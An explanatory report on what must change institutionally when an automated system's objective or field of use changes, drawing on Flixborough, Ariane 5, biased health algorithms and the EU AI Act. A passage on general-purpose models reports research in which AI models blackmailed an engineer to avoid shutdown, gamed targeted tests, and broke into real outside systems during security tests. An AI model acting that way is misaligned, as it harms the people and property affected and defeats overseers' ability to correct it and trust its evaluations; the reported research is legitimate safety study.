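# Institutional changes needed when an automated system's objective and field of use change

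## Specification, application domain and the institutions around them

Automated systems rank job applicants, set drug doses, plan delivery routes and pick the next video on a phone. Before such a system goes into use, somebody usually approves it: a product team, a hospital committee, sometimes a public regulator. That approval tends to cover one objective in one field of use. But software is easy to redirect, and organisations later change the objective or move the system into a new field while the tests, paperwork and reviewers behind the first approval stay the same. The institutional problem is to determine what else must change when a system's objective or field changes, and who is entitled to require those changes.

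A system's specification is what developers build it to do: its objective, the inputs it receives, the actions it can take and its constraints. Its application domain is the setting in which people use it, including the people, tasks, data, rules and consequences involved.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a simple hypothetical video recommender. A video starts when the user opens the app, the user can swipe to skip it, and another follows when it ends. The system's action is the choice of the next video, and its inputs are the videos this user has watched and skipped. Its objective is total watch-time, which it learns to increase by trial and error (reinforcement learning). A real service might add constraints, such as keeping violent clips off children's accounts or limiting how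 often one topic repeats.

This still leaves open what the app is for. At home, the domain consists of adults who want entertainment and creators who earn money from views, and a bad recommendation wastes a few minutes. In a classroom, it consists of pupils who cannot leave and a teacher with a syllabus, and a bad recommendation takes up part of a lesson. Watch-time is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about, and it may be tolerable at home but poor in the classroom.

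Domains can also differ in roles, authority structures and time pressure, which Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) count as parts of the "context of use" in *Update Opacity*, a philosophical paper on AI systems that change after release. A clinician may have access to a system's documentation but no realistic chance to read it during acute care. On that reading, an outpatient clinic and an emergency ward are different domains even if they are in the same hospital and use the same software.

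### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Specification | Domain | Example with the video app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the objective | New | Same | The company replaces watch-time with the number of long comments |
| Only the domain | Same | New | A school uses the app, unaltered, to choose clips for lessons |
| Both | New | New | The school adopts the app and rewards quiz scores instead of watch-time |
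| Neither, on purpose | Same | Drifts | Creators learn what the app favours and make angrier videos |

A change of objective can look small because the underlying model may stay the same. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that identical traffic models produce different suggested routes depending on whether the algorithm optimises arrival time or fuel consumption. Any test of the model's traffic predictions would give the same score in both cases.

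Repurposing means putting a deployed system to a use other than the one its reviewers assessed, with or without technical changes. It covers both school examples, and the one with no technical change is harder to notice. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of technology between a system's techno-function (its core technical operation), its use-function (what it lets users do) and its social function (the role it comes to play in society). When the school adopts the unaltered app, the techno-function is still to find the clip that holds attention. The use-function has changed from entertainment to teaching, but a log of software versions would not show this change.

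An application domain can drift without anyone deciding to change it. A new law or a recession can alter it from outside, and so can the deployed system itself, which Gilbert, Dean and colleagues call exo-feedback. For example, creators may turn to outrage because a recommendation system promotes it. Neither kind of drift shows up as a change to the product, but an operator has less excuse for missing the kind its own system causes.

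In practice, changes do not fit neatly into the rows of the table. Suppose developers let the recommender plan further ahead, so that it learns to recognise when a user is about to log off and intervenes. The users and the nominal objective are the same, but according to the white paper, the system starts to shape behaviour rather than predict it. Even a routine update affects the application domain, because users have learned when to trust the old version. Ferrario and Hatherley observe that users can keep relying on a mental model of the old system after it has been replaced.

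### What an approval covers

An approval covers a specification together with a domain. Safety engineers have long included both in their definitions. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case as a method in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, quote the definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) set a similar limit in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, their proposal for the US Department of Defense, in which confidence in a system depends on it operating within its defined scope, including after release.

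The approver has to write down where the scope ends. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends stating what lies inside the assured system, what counts as its environment, what is out of scope, and how the system may change while the safety claim lasts. In its worked example, a company called RobotCorp uses an AI coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp vouches for the agent as it has configured it, but expressly not for the underlying model. The safety argument also depends on the wider network, the company's other functions and the regulatory environment, but does not assure them. Stating the scope matters most for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and have no single domain, because their specification and domain are paired only when somebody configures the model for a job.

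Changing either the objective or the field of use removes some of the evidence for the approval, and which evidence is lost depends on which of the two changed. If the school adopts the app unaltered, the security tests probably still hold, and the evidence that the system can predict what holds attention may too. But the evidence that holding attention does people no harm no longer applies, because it came from adults at leisure. If the company instead changes the objective and keeps its audience, what it knows about that audience still applies, but its tests of what the system recommends do not.

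Losing the grounds for a claim about a system doesn't prove that the system is dangerous. The app might be excellent in schools, but nobody has shown that yet. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, states, "A deployment claim can lapse without an obvious failure." The relevant changes it lists range from replaced sensors to new tasks, new users and expanded operating domains.

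Even if every change weakens an approval, changing nothing is not the safest course, because an unchanged system fits its domain less well as the domain drifts. Nor does every change require starting the approval again. Under the same framework, each safety-relevant change needs an impact analysis, with targeted tests for minor changes and perhaps a renewed evaluation of the whole system for major ones.

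### Who decides what

The developer chooses the objective, inputs and actions, and states the intended purpose, which is the use for which it supplies the system. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, chooses the setting, including which staff and customers are involved and how much weight an output receives. A reviewer, who may be inside either organisation or outside both, examines the evidence and accepts or rejects the case for use. A regulator sets minimum requirements for a whole class of systems and in some fields decides whether a product may enter the market. The people affected, such as viewers, pupils or patients, normally decide very little, though they can complain or, where possible, leave.

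When one organisation develops a system and another deploys it, neither is responsible by default for making sure the specification suits the domain. The developer can change the objective in an update without knowing how each customer uses the output, and the deployer can move the system to another department without knowing why the developer chose that objective. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues imagine a public agency that buys a system to recommend when businesses should close and reopen during the COVID-19 pandemic. The officials do not know the technical choices behind the recommendations, and the vendor lacks the expertise to judge which uses are sound.

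Adding reviewers does not necessarily close the gap. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that checks a robot for familiar software flaws while a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group checks whether a subtly altered input could make the robot move dangerously, so the robot looks acceptable in both reviews despite this weakness. It can also be unclear who has authority over a system. When Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues documented BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, they asked, among other things, who had a say in its specification and who could veto its public operation.

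### From pipework to objectives

The chemical industry learned to treat modification as a hazard after an explosion on 1 June 1974 wrecked the Nypro works at Flixborough in England, which made a raw material for nylon. The explosion killed 28 people on the site and injured 36, and a preliminary survey found damage to 1,821 houses. The Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of the official inquiry, traces the explosion to a repair made two months earlier.

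Staff had found a crack about six feet long in one of six linked reactors, which held hot cyclohexane, a liquid comparable with petrol. At a meeting the next morning, while the post of works engineer was vacant, they decided to remove the reactor and bridge the gap with a pipe. The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site measured 20 inches. Workers welded a dog-leg from it, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody calculated whether the bent pipe and the flexible bellows at its ends would withstand the load, or consulted the bellows manufacturer's guide. Staff tested the assembly for leaks, at a pressure below the setting of the safety valve.

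The assembly held until a restart on 1 June. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers, a slight rise in pressure was enough to twist the pipe, at a level well below the point at which the relief valve would have opened. At least one technician had habitually let pressure climb above the working level during start-up. The inquiry stresses that this was not dangerous in the plant as originally designed, but the plant had since changed and the operating limits were still those of the original design.

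There is still some disagreement about the technical cause. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, says that a fire on a nearby 8-inch pipe may have caused the rupture, a theory that the inquiry examined at length and rejected. Both accounts agree that the company modified the plant without properly assessing the consequences, which is the failure that matters here. The inquiry recommended that modifications meet the same standards of design, construction, testing and maintenance as the original plant, and that a competent person inspect hazardous pressure systems after any significant modification and before restart.

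Engineers now call this discipline management of change, and IChemE ranks it as the most widely recognised development to follow from the disaster. In its modern form, as Mundy describes it in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, reviewers come from several disciplines and are sufficiently independent of whoever proposed the change, and temporary changes have a due date. Changes of personnel also count, and the absence of a works engineer at Flixborough shows why.

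Mundy also notes that the crack began with a change nobody recognised as one. Staff had sprayed an earlier leak with cooling water, and nitrate in the water corroded the steel. He warns that people are tempted to bypass a slow review process. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012) reports a later accident at a plant that had also installed temporary piping without a review, so having a rule does not guarantee that people follow it.

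AI researchers still draw on this history. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common accuracy score, draws lessons for AI from earlier disasters, including the dangers of constant rush and of merely symbolic compliance. Both have parallels at Flixborough, where the meeting focused on restarting as quickly as possible. Management of change is used to check whether a modified plant still meets the standard. Nypro's engineers had a British Standard to consult, and everyone agreed on what the plant was for. The analogy with automated decision systems is limited because people may disagree about the system's objective.

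The white paper by Gilbert and colleagues starts from that dispute. In ordinary machine learning, they argue, the main risks lie in the outputs, which an auditor can check afterwards. In reinforcement learning the risks begin with the specification, because the designer decides beforehand what counts as reward, what the system observes and how far ahead it plans. A self-driving car that plans only a moment ahead may brake hard at each stop sign, while one that plans miles ahead may drive slowly to save fuel and anger the drivers behind it. Both cars do what their specifications reward, so somebody has to decide which kind of driving is wanted on the road.

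The white paper argues that system managers, courts and regulators must judge whether the optimised behaviour suits the domain. Designers can measure effects and adjust the reward faster than any legislature can act, but they have no complete list of what matters on a city's roads. Letting them compute what counts as a good outcome would also displace the politics through which people contest bad definitions of it. To inform the institutions' judgement, the white paper proposes Reward Reports, documents that record what a system optimises and why. It extends the argument beyond reinforcement learning, since engineers who keep retraining a prediction model towards a company target are doing by hand what reinforcement learning automates.

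The argument is conceptual and is based on hypothetical systems and reported harms from social media. It includes no trial in which a court or agency judged better with such documents. Its narrower claim, that an accuracy test cannot determine whether an objective is appropriate for a domain, seems hard to deny.

An institution's tasks follow a rough order. It first has to understand why a system that worked in one domain may fail in another. It then needs a rule for deciding which changes require a new approval (EU law uses the term "substantial modification"). It can approve some changes in advance. For the rest, it needs records that stay with the system, a review body that can refuse a new use, and settled rules on who may change the objective or the permitted uses. Because these arrangements will sometimes fail, it also has to establish who is legally responsible for the harm. Finally,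 it has to introduce the system in the new domain on a limited scale, monitor it, and withdraw it if necessary.

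## Why a system approved for one domain may fail in another

Reinforcement learning has a compact notation for how well a system performs, and it helps to explain why success in one domain is weak evidence about another. The system's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π, and D stands for the application domain. Performance is then

J(π, D) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, T is the number of steps the designer counts, and E means the average over everything that could happen when the policy runs in that domain. In the video app, a step is one video, the reward is the time the user spends watching it, and J is average total watch-time. Designers often also discount rewards, shrinking each one by a constant factor for every step of delay, so a minute watched today counts for more than a minute watched next week.

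An approval rests on an estimate of J in the domain where testers measured it. The system may perform better or worse in another domain, and more tests in the first domain will not show which.

The most familiar reason a system may fail in a new domain is that its inputs change. A class of eleven-year-olds, for example, produces viewing histories unlike those of adults at home, and the policy may have been trained on few histories like theirs.

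The same action may also have different effects in a new domain. Gilbert and colleagues use the term control feedback for the loop in which a system acts, observes the result and acts again, as a thermostat does. A thermostat following the same rule will keep a less steady temperature in a draughtier building. Pupils in a classroom cannot swipe a video away, so a video playing to the end is no longer evidence that anyone liked it. If the system keeps learning by trial and error after the move, its policy will also change and soon differ from the one reviewers approved.

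In a new domain, a proxy can track the goal less closely, as watch-time does in the classroom, and each kind of error can become more or less harmful.

It is harder to detect changes in how well the proxy tracks the goal or in how much harm errors do, because the operator normally keeps calculating J with the old reward. Watch-time at the school could therefore look excellent even if students were learning little.

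### Base rates and error costs

A change of inputs can cause harm even when a system distinguishes cases as well as before. Suppose a screening test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it detects 90% of people who have a condition, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it correctly clears 90% of people who do not. A specialist clinic approves it for patients, half of whom have the condition. Of 10,000 patients, 5,000 have the condition, and the test detects 4,500 of them. It also flags 500 of the 5,000 who do not have it. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct, is 4,500 / 5,000, or 90%.

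A health service then offers the same test to the general population, where 1% have the condition. Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and the test detects 90. It wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy people. The PPV is now 90 / 1,080, or about 8%. For any base rate b,

PPV = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

The test is right about 90% of people in both places, so overall accuracy would not show the change. In the general population, calling everyone healthy would be right 99% of the time. The calculation also favors the test, because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same after the move. Patients at a specialist clinic often have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect.

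Error costs matter when an operator has to turn a probability into a decision. Suppose a system gives a case a probability p of being a true positive. Acting on the case risks a false alarm, at an average cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Holding back risks a miss, at an average cost of p × the cost of a miss. Acting is cheaper when p is above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

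If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. If the ratio is reversed, it is 0.9. A case with a probability of 0.3 calls for action in one domain and none in the other, even if the probability is correct in both. (The formula assumes accurate probabilities and no cost for correct decisions.)

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) compares two settings in which opposite errors may do more harm. When software screens CVs, passing a weak candidate gives the employer a little extra work, whereas rejecting a strong one ends that person's chances. In criminal justice, a false positive may be the worse error because it can keep a person locked up. People can dispute these judgements, but Selbst and colleagues argue that they have to come from the social setting because mathematics alone cannot supply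 them.

The two effects also compound. In the general population, a person who tests positive has an 8% chance of being ill, which is below even the lower threshold of 0.1. Treating all 1,080 people who test positive would cause 990 false alarms with a loss of 1 each, while treating none of them would cause 90 misses with a loss of 9 each, or 810 in total. A positive result that was well worth acting on in the clinic is therefore not enough on its own to justify treatment here, even though a miss is still nine times as bad as a false alarm.

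### Three documented failures

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its maiden flight on 4 June 1996. According to the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the unit that measured the rocket's movement was nearly identical to the one on Ariane 4, including its software. One software function aligned the unit before launch and did nothing useful after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running until about 40 seconds into the flight so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function, but its engineers kept it so that both rockets would have common software, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

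Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after main-engine ignition, a value related to that velocity became too large for the software to convert from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit, which had identical hardware and software, shut down about a twentieth of a second later. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

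Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this type of error but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, and on Ariane 4 the horizontal value did stay within its limit. But the Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. Tests of the unit followed the specification and so missed the fault. Simulations of the whole flight could have caught it, but in 1992 the project decided to use software models instead of the real units, partly because it considered the real units already qualified.

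After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the software with the actual trajectory. Furniss reported in *Flight International* that the corrective measures could cost up to $320 million. In the notation above, π stayed the same but D changed, so an input that could not occur on one rocket was normal on the other. The Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the code about such values and check it against the equipment's restrictions on use. This is feasible for a rocket because its trajectory is known beforehand, but it is much harder to list a system's implicit assumptions about people.

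The proxy was the weak point in the second case. US health systems used a commercial model to select patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs, but the model predicted medical costs rather than health needs, as Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The researchers compared the risk scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Among patients the model rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

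The model worked as a forecast of spending, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so using predicted spending to measure need understated the needs of Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

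Chicago Booth reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health. This change of objective cut the bias by 84% according to HealthExec, or 86% according to Chicago Booth. A test of how well the model predicted cost would not have shown the improvement.

An insurer planning next year's budget needs a forecast of costs, and the original model might have passed any review for that purpose. Using the forecast to allocate care changed the consequences of its errors. Obermeyer and colleagues do not describe anyone moving the model from budgeting to care, so the mismatch may have been there from the start. Their figures cover one product as it was in 2019.

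A model can also do worse in a new place even when its objective and purpose stay the same. Epic, an American maker of hospital record software, supplied hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the same model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert level the study examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and about 12% of the flagged patients had it.

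That last figure partly reflects the base rate, since sepsis occurred in only 7% of stays. But the AUC does not depend on the base rate, so something else must have lowered it. The patients, the way staff kept records, or the definition of sepsis may have differed between the two evaluations. Whatever the cause, Epic's own results did not predict how the model would perform in Michigan. The study covers one health system and is now five years old, so it does not show how well current sepsis models work.

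### The portability trap

Selbst and colleagues use the term "portability trap" for the failure to understand that an algorithm designed for one social context may be misleading or harmful in another. They trace it to programmers' training, where reusable code is considered skilful and elegant. Machine learning practitioners also group problems by type of task, which adds to the temptation to reuse systems. Predicting who will reoffend, default on a loan or be a bad employee is binary classification in each case, so a better classifier looks like progress on all three.

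Selbst and colleagues argue that a system can fail in a new setting for reasons other than differences in data. Suppose a court adopts a risk-assessment tool with a guarantee that, at certain thresholds, racial disparity in treatment will stay below a set limit. The tool only makes recommendations, which judges can ignore. If they do so more often in some types of case, the guarantee can fail even when the tool's output is exactly as promised. Designers could build one court's habits into the system, but the better they did so, the less it would suit another court. Selbst and colleagues conclude that a system properly designed for its social context is not portable, and they warn that transfer can fail even between two jurisdictions that use a tool for the same job.

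Engineers can adjust a model to new data using methods known as domain adaptation and transfer learning. Selbst and colleagues accept that these methods provide a limited degree of portability, but object that they represent context only as a statistical shift in the features and labels. The four changes described earlier illustrate this limitation. Data from the new domain can show that the inputs look different or that the base rate has fallen to 1%, but not that a false alarm now puts somebody in jail. They can show that cost is a poor proxy for illness only if somebody is also measuring illness.

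However, the conclusion that such systems are not portable seems too strong. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often systems fail when moved to a new setting, and two courts may have enough in common for one tool to serve both. The paper is more useful as a reason to list the assumptions about the first setting that are built into a system and to check whether each holds in the next.

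### Design choices to reopen after a move

The white paper by Gilbert and colleagues describes four choices that the designer of a reinforcement learning system must make, and a risk associated with each. It treats these choices as part of the original design, but a reviewer can ask about them again whenever the domain changes.

How far ahead a system should plan may depend on where it is used. The white paper contrasts a self-driving car on a four-lane highway with one at a complex intersection in Manhattan, and raises the question of how a designer could show control over the car's behaviour in both. Planning further ahead also draws in more information, which may then pass between people who would not normally share it. If a school let the video app plan over a whole term, the app might use what pupils watch at home to choose their lessons.

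When a system moves to a new domain, its reward may no longer be a good stand-in for the goal. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the system satisfies its objective as written but defeats the purpose. Designers can identify any metric with an outsized role by removing one component of the reward at a time and observing how behaviour changes. Several workable rewards may remain. To choose between them, the white paper suggests that someone training a machine to wash dishes should ask whether the job is more like designing a dishwasher or teaching a child. A dishwasher works to its own measure of a clean dish, and people rearrange the kitchen around it, whereas a child learns to wash dishes the way the household already does. A team that brings a system into a school or hospital should likewise know whether the system is meant to fit existing practice or people are expected to change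 their practice to suit it.

Designers leave out information to make a system's learning faster or more reliable. A car that keeps a standard distance behind other road users is far easier to train than one that watches pedestrians' eyes for signs that they are about to cross. This omission matters little on a motorway but could be dangerous in a town centre. The white paper's example of such an omission, now several years old, is Tesla's decision to rely on cameras alone for Autopilot, which the company made without documenting the effect on behaviour such as following distance. Gilbert and colleagues fear that once such a system dominates a domain, public agencies will redesign the domain to suit its sensors. They call this regulatory capture, though the term usually describes an agency serving the industry it oversees.

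A system that behaved well alone, or among slow human competitors, may behave differently among other automated systems. Under Goodhart's law, an attempt to control a metric may backfire once other parties learn to respond to it strategically. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly produced a trillion-dollar market loss. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to show that any losses are contained and to document beforehand how their systems could incorporate one another's policies. They concede that the second demand was beyond the theory of the time.

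### Do general-purpose models escape the problem?

Ariane 5's guidance unit, the cost model and the sepsis model were all narrow systems. A general-purpose model has learned from text about almost every field, so it may be less likely to encounter an entirely new domain. An operator can also tell a language model where it is working, whereas Ariane's software could not detect that it was on a different rocket. Given the base rate and the harm each kind of error does, a current model can do both of the calculations above. But somebody has to know those figures and supply them, and broad training doesn't settle whether a hospital should accept cost as a proxy for need.

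A model may also be competent in a new domain but not behave there as its earlier tests led reviewers to expect. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's safety training for its Claude 4 models consisted overwhelmingly of chat conversations. This had been sufficient while people mostly used the models for chat, but it was not when a model worked as an agent, taking actions with software tools. In fictional test scenarios, models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers mainly blame gaps in the safety training, which suggests that training suited to chat did not transfer well to work as an agent.

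The researchers then tested which kinds of training would carry over, using scenarios that give a model an incentive to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of them, about 85 million tokens (fragments of words), brought it to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of different material, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave),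 the rate was 19%.

Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect. A good score on a test the developer trained for is therefore poor evidence about a new use. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story was not called Claude. Companies that build products on such models often rename them, so a change of name may also call for a new test. The experiments used older models and invented situations, and the researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

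Other results from researchers at Anthropic and its fellows programme are mixed on whether the effects of training carry over to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on documents they had trained on earlier. A reviewer who knows only the last stage of training may therefore be unable to predict how a model will behave in an unfamiliar setting.

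Alignment training "often generalizes poorly", according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a December account of work at Anthropic. Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed that well-chosen training can generalize but did not show that training usually does.

Lindsey also mentions cyber exploits that AI systems directed at real people and systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The task assigned for the simulated domain, breaking into a computer, became an attack on somebody's property in the real one.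 The models discounted the evidence that they were not in a simulation.

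## Deciding which changes need a new approval

In Anthropic's security tests, the people in charge did not know that the domain had changed. More often, an organisation knows what has changed and has to decide whether the old approval still covers it. Nobody can repeat every test after every software update, so regulators write trigger rules, which set out the changes that need a new approval.

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for AI systems in riskier uses. Under the Act, a new purpose can require a new approval, as can a technical change, so the rule covers both the approved system and its approved use.

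### The test in the EU AI Act

The rule applies to high-risk systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety check, as many medical devices do. Others are high-risk because their intended purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. All high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Before supplying such a system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that it does.

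Article 3(23) of the Act defines a "substantial modification". The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* reproduces in full, comes down to four questions:

1. Did the change happen after the provider put the system on the market or into service?
2. Did the initial conformity assessment foresee or plan the change? If so, it is not a substantial modification.
3. Does the change affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems?
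4. Does it modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system?

An unplanned change is substantial if the answer to either of the last two questions is yes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment and that the law treats the modified system as a new one. The paper was published by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Some members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared.

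Whether a system's purpose has changed depends largely on what the provider has written. Under the Act, the intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider gives in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A product described as ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs will move outside its original assessment sooner than one described as supporting recruitment. But a vendor that uses the broader description has to show compliance for every kind of recruitment it covers. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, since the breadth of the first assessment determines who bears the burden of later ones.

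The exception for planned changes matters most for systems that continue to learn after release. Under Article 43(4), a change in such a system's performance does not count if the provider settled it in advance at the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the change must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. (US medical regulators approve comparable plans together with the device.)

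The definition does not clearly cover some changes that can undermine an approval. It begins with "a change to an AI system", so it excludes a system that stays the same while its domain drifts, though the provider must still monitor the system after release. It is also debatable whether moving an unaltered system into a new domain is a change "to" the system, although CERRE treats compliance and purpose as separate triggers, which suggests that a new purpose is enough even if the software stays the same.

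### Dates and missing guidance

No hiring tool has yet had to pass this test. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026 and also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change Articles 3(23) or 43(4).

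The lawmakers agreed to the delay because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

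Systems already in use when the regulation's high-risk rules start come under those rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. Until then, the provider can keep selling units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A recital in the original Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to substantial modification, so the same threshold determines whether an older system becomes subject to the high-risk rules. A vendor with an old hiring tool therefore has a reason to leave its design unchanged, even if an update would improve it.

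Among the systems on the list of uses, outside bodies currently assess only biometric ones, such as face recognition. The vendor of a hiring tool decides whether its own change is substantial and, if it is, carries out the new assessment itself.

Article 96 obliges the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. The Commission listed them for 2026 in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, an announcement that MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) dates to early December 2025. A year later, it had apparently not published them. Companies now writing their first conformity assessments have to guess which later changes will count as substantial.

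### The Blue Guide criteria

The idea of a substantial modification comes from EU law on ordinary products. The Commission explains that law in a notice known as the Blue Guide, and CERRE sets out the criteria from the 2022 edition. A modified product counts as a new one when:

- its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee;
- it now poses a different kind of hazard, or a greater risk, of the sort that the applicable EU law is meant to control; and
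- somebody makes the product available or puts it into service.

If a workshop fits a much faster motor to a saw, the saw's performance changes and it may throw fragments that the old guard cannot stop, so it is a new product once someone puts it into use. Replacing a worn blade with an identical one is maintenance. The Blue Guide also allows software updates and repairs to be treated as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

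The AI Act keeps the Blue Guide's comparison with an original assessment, but under the Act a new purpose is enough by itself. The Blue Guide joins its criteria with "and", so the hazard or the risk must change too. The Act also refers to compliance being "affected", whereas the Blue Guide refers to an increase in risk. CERRE describes the Act's definition as neutral about the direction of a change, since a substantial modification might take a system out of the high-risk category. On a literal reading, an unplanned update that made a hiring tool more accurate for every group of applicants could still count as a substantial modification.

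In a new assessment under the Blue Guide, the manufacturer does not have to repeat tests or write new documents for aspects that the modification does not affect. If the same approach applies to AI, a vendor whose tool has a new purpose could keep its security test results and redo the tests for accuracy and bias. The Blue Guide is not binding, but the EU's Machinery Regulation will give a similar definition legal force from January 2027.

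### The hiring example

CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the system for ranking candidates against a defined competency profile for entry-level retail jobs. Later, the retailer's human resources (HR) department starts using it to evaluate existing employees for promotion as well, feeding it performance reviews and attendance records that the original model was neither trained nor validated on. HR also adds a feature that analyses video recordings and recommends whether a candidate suits the position.

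Any one of these three changes might trigger a new assessment. Promotion is a separate use on the Act's list, so the intended purpose has changed. The new records may alter the system's accuracy and the errors it makes, and the video feature brings risks that a system for reading applications never had. CERRE concludes that the changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. (Under Article 25, an organisation that makes such a modification can itself become the provider.)

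The limits of the vendor's evidence also support this conclusion. Its tests may have shown that the tool could pick good shelf-stackers from job applications, but they could not have shown that attendance predicts who will manage a shop well, or that it does so fairly for employees who have been on sick leave or cared for a child. A rejected outside applicant can apply elsewhere, while an employee who gets a low score may have to stay with the employer that holds it.

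CERRE then breaks the example into four smaller changes and leaves their status open. They are not equally doubtful.

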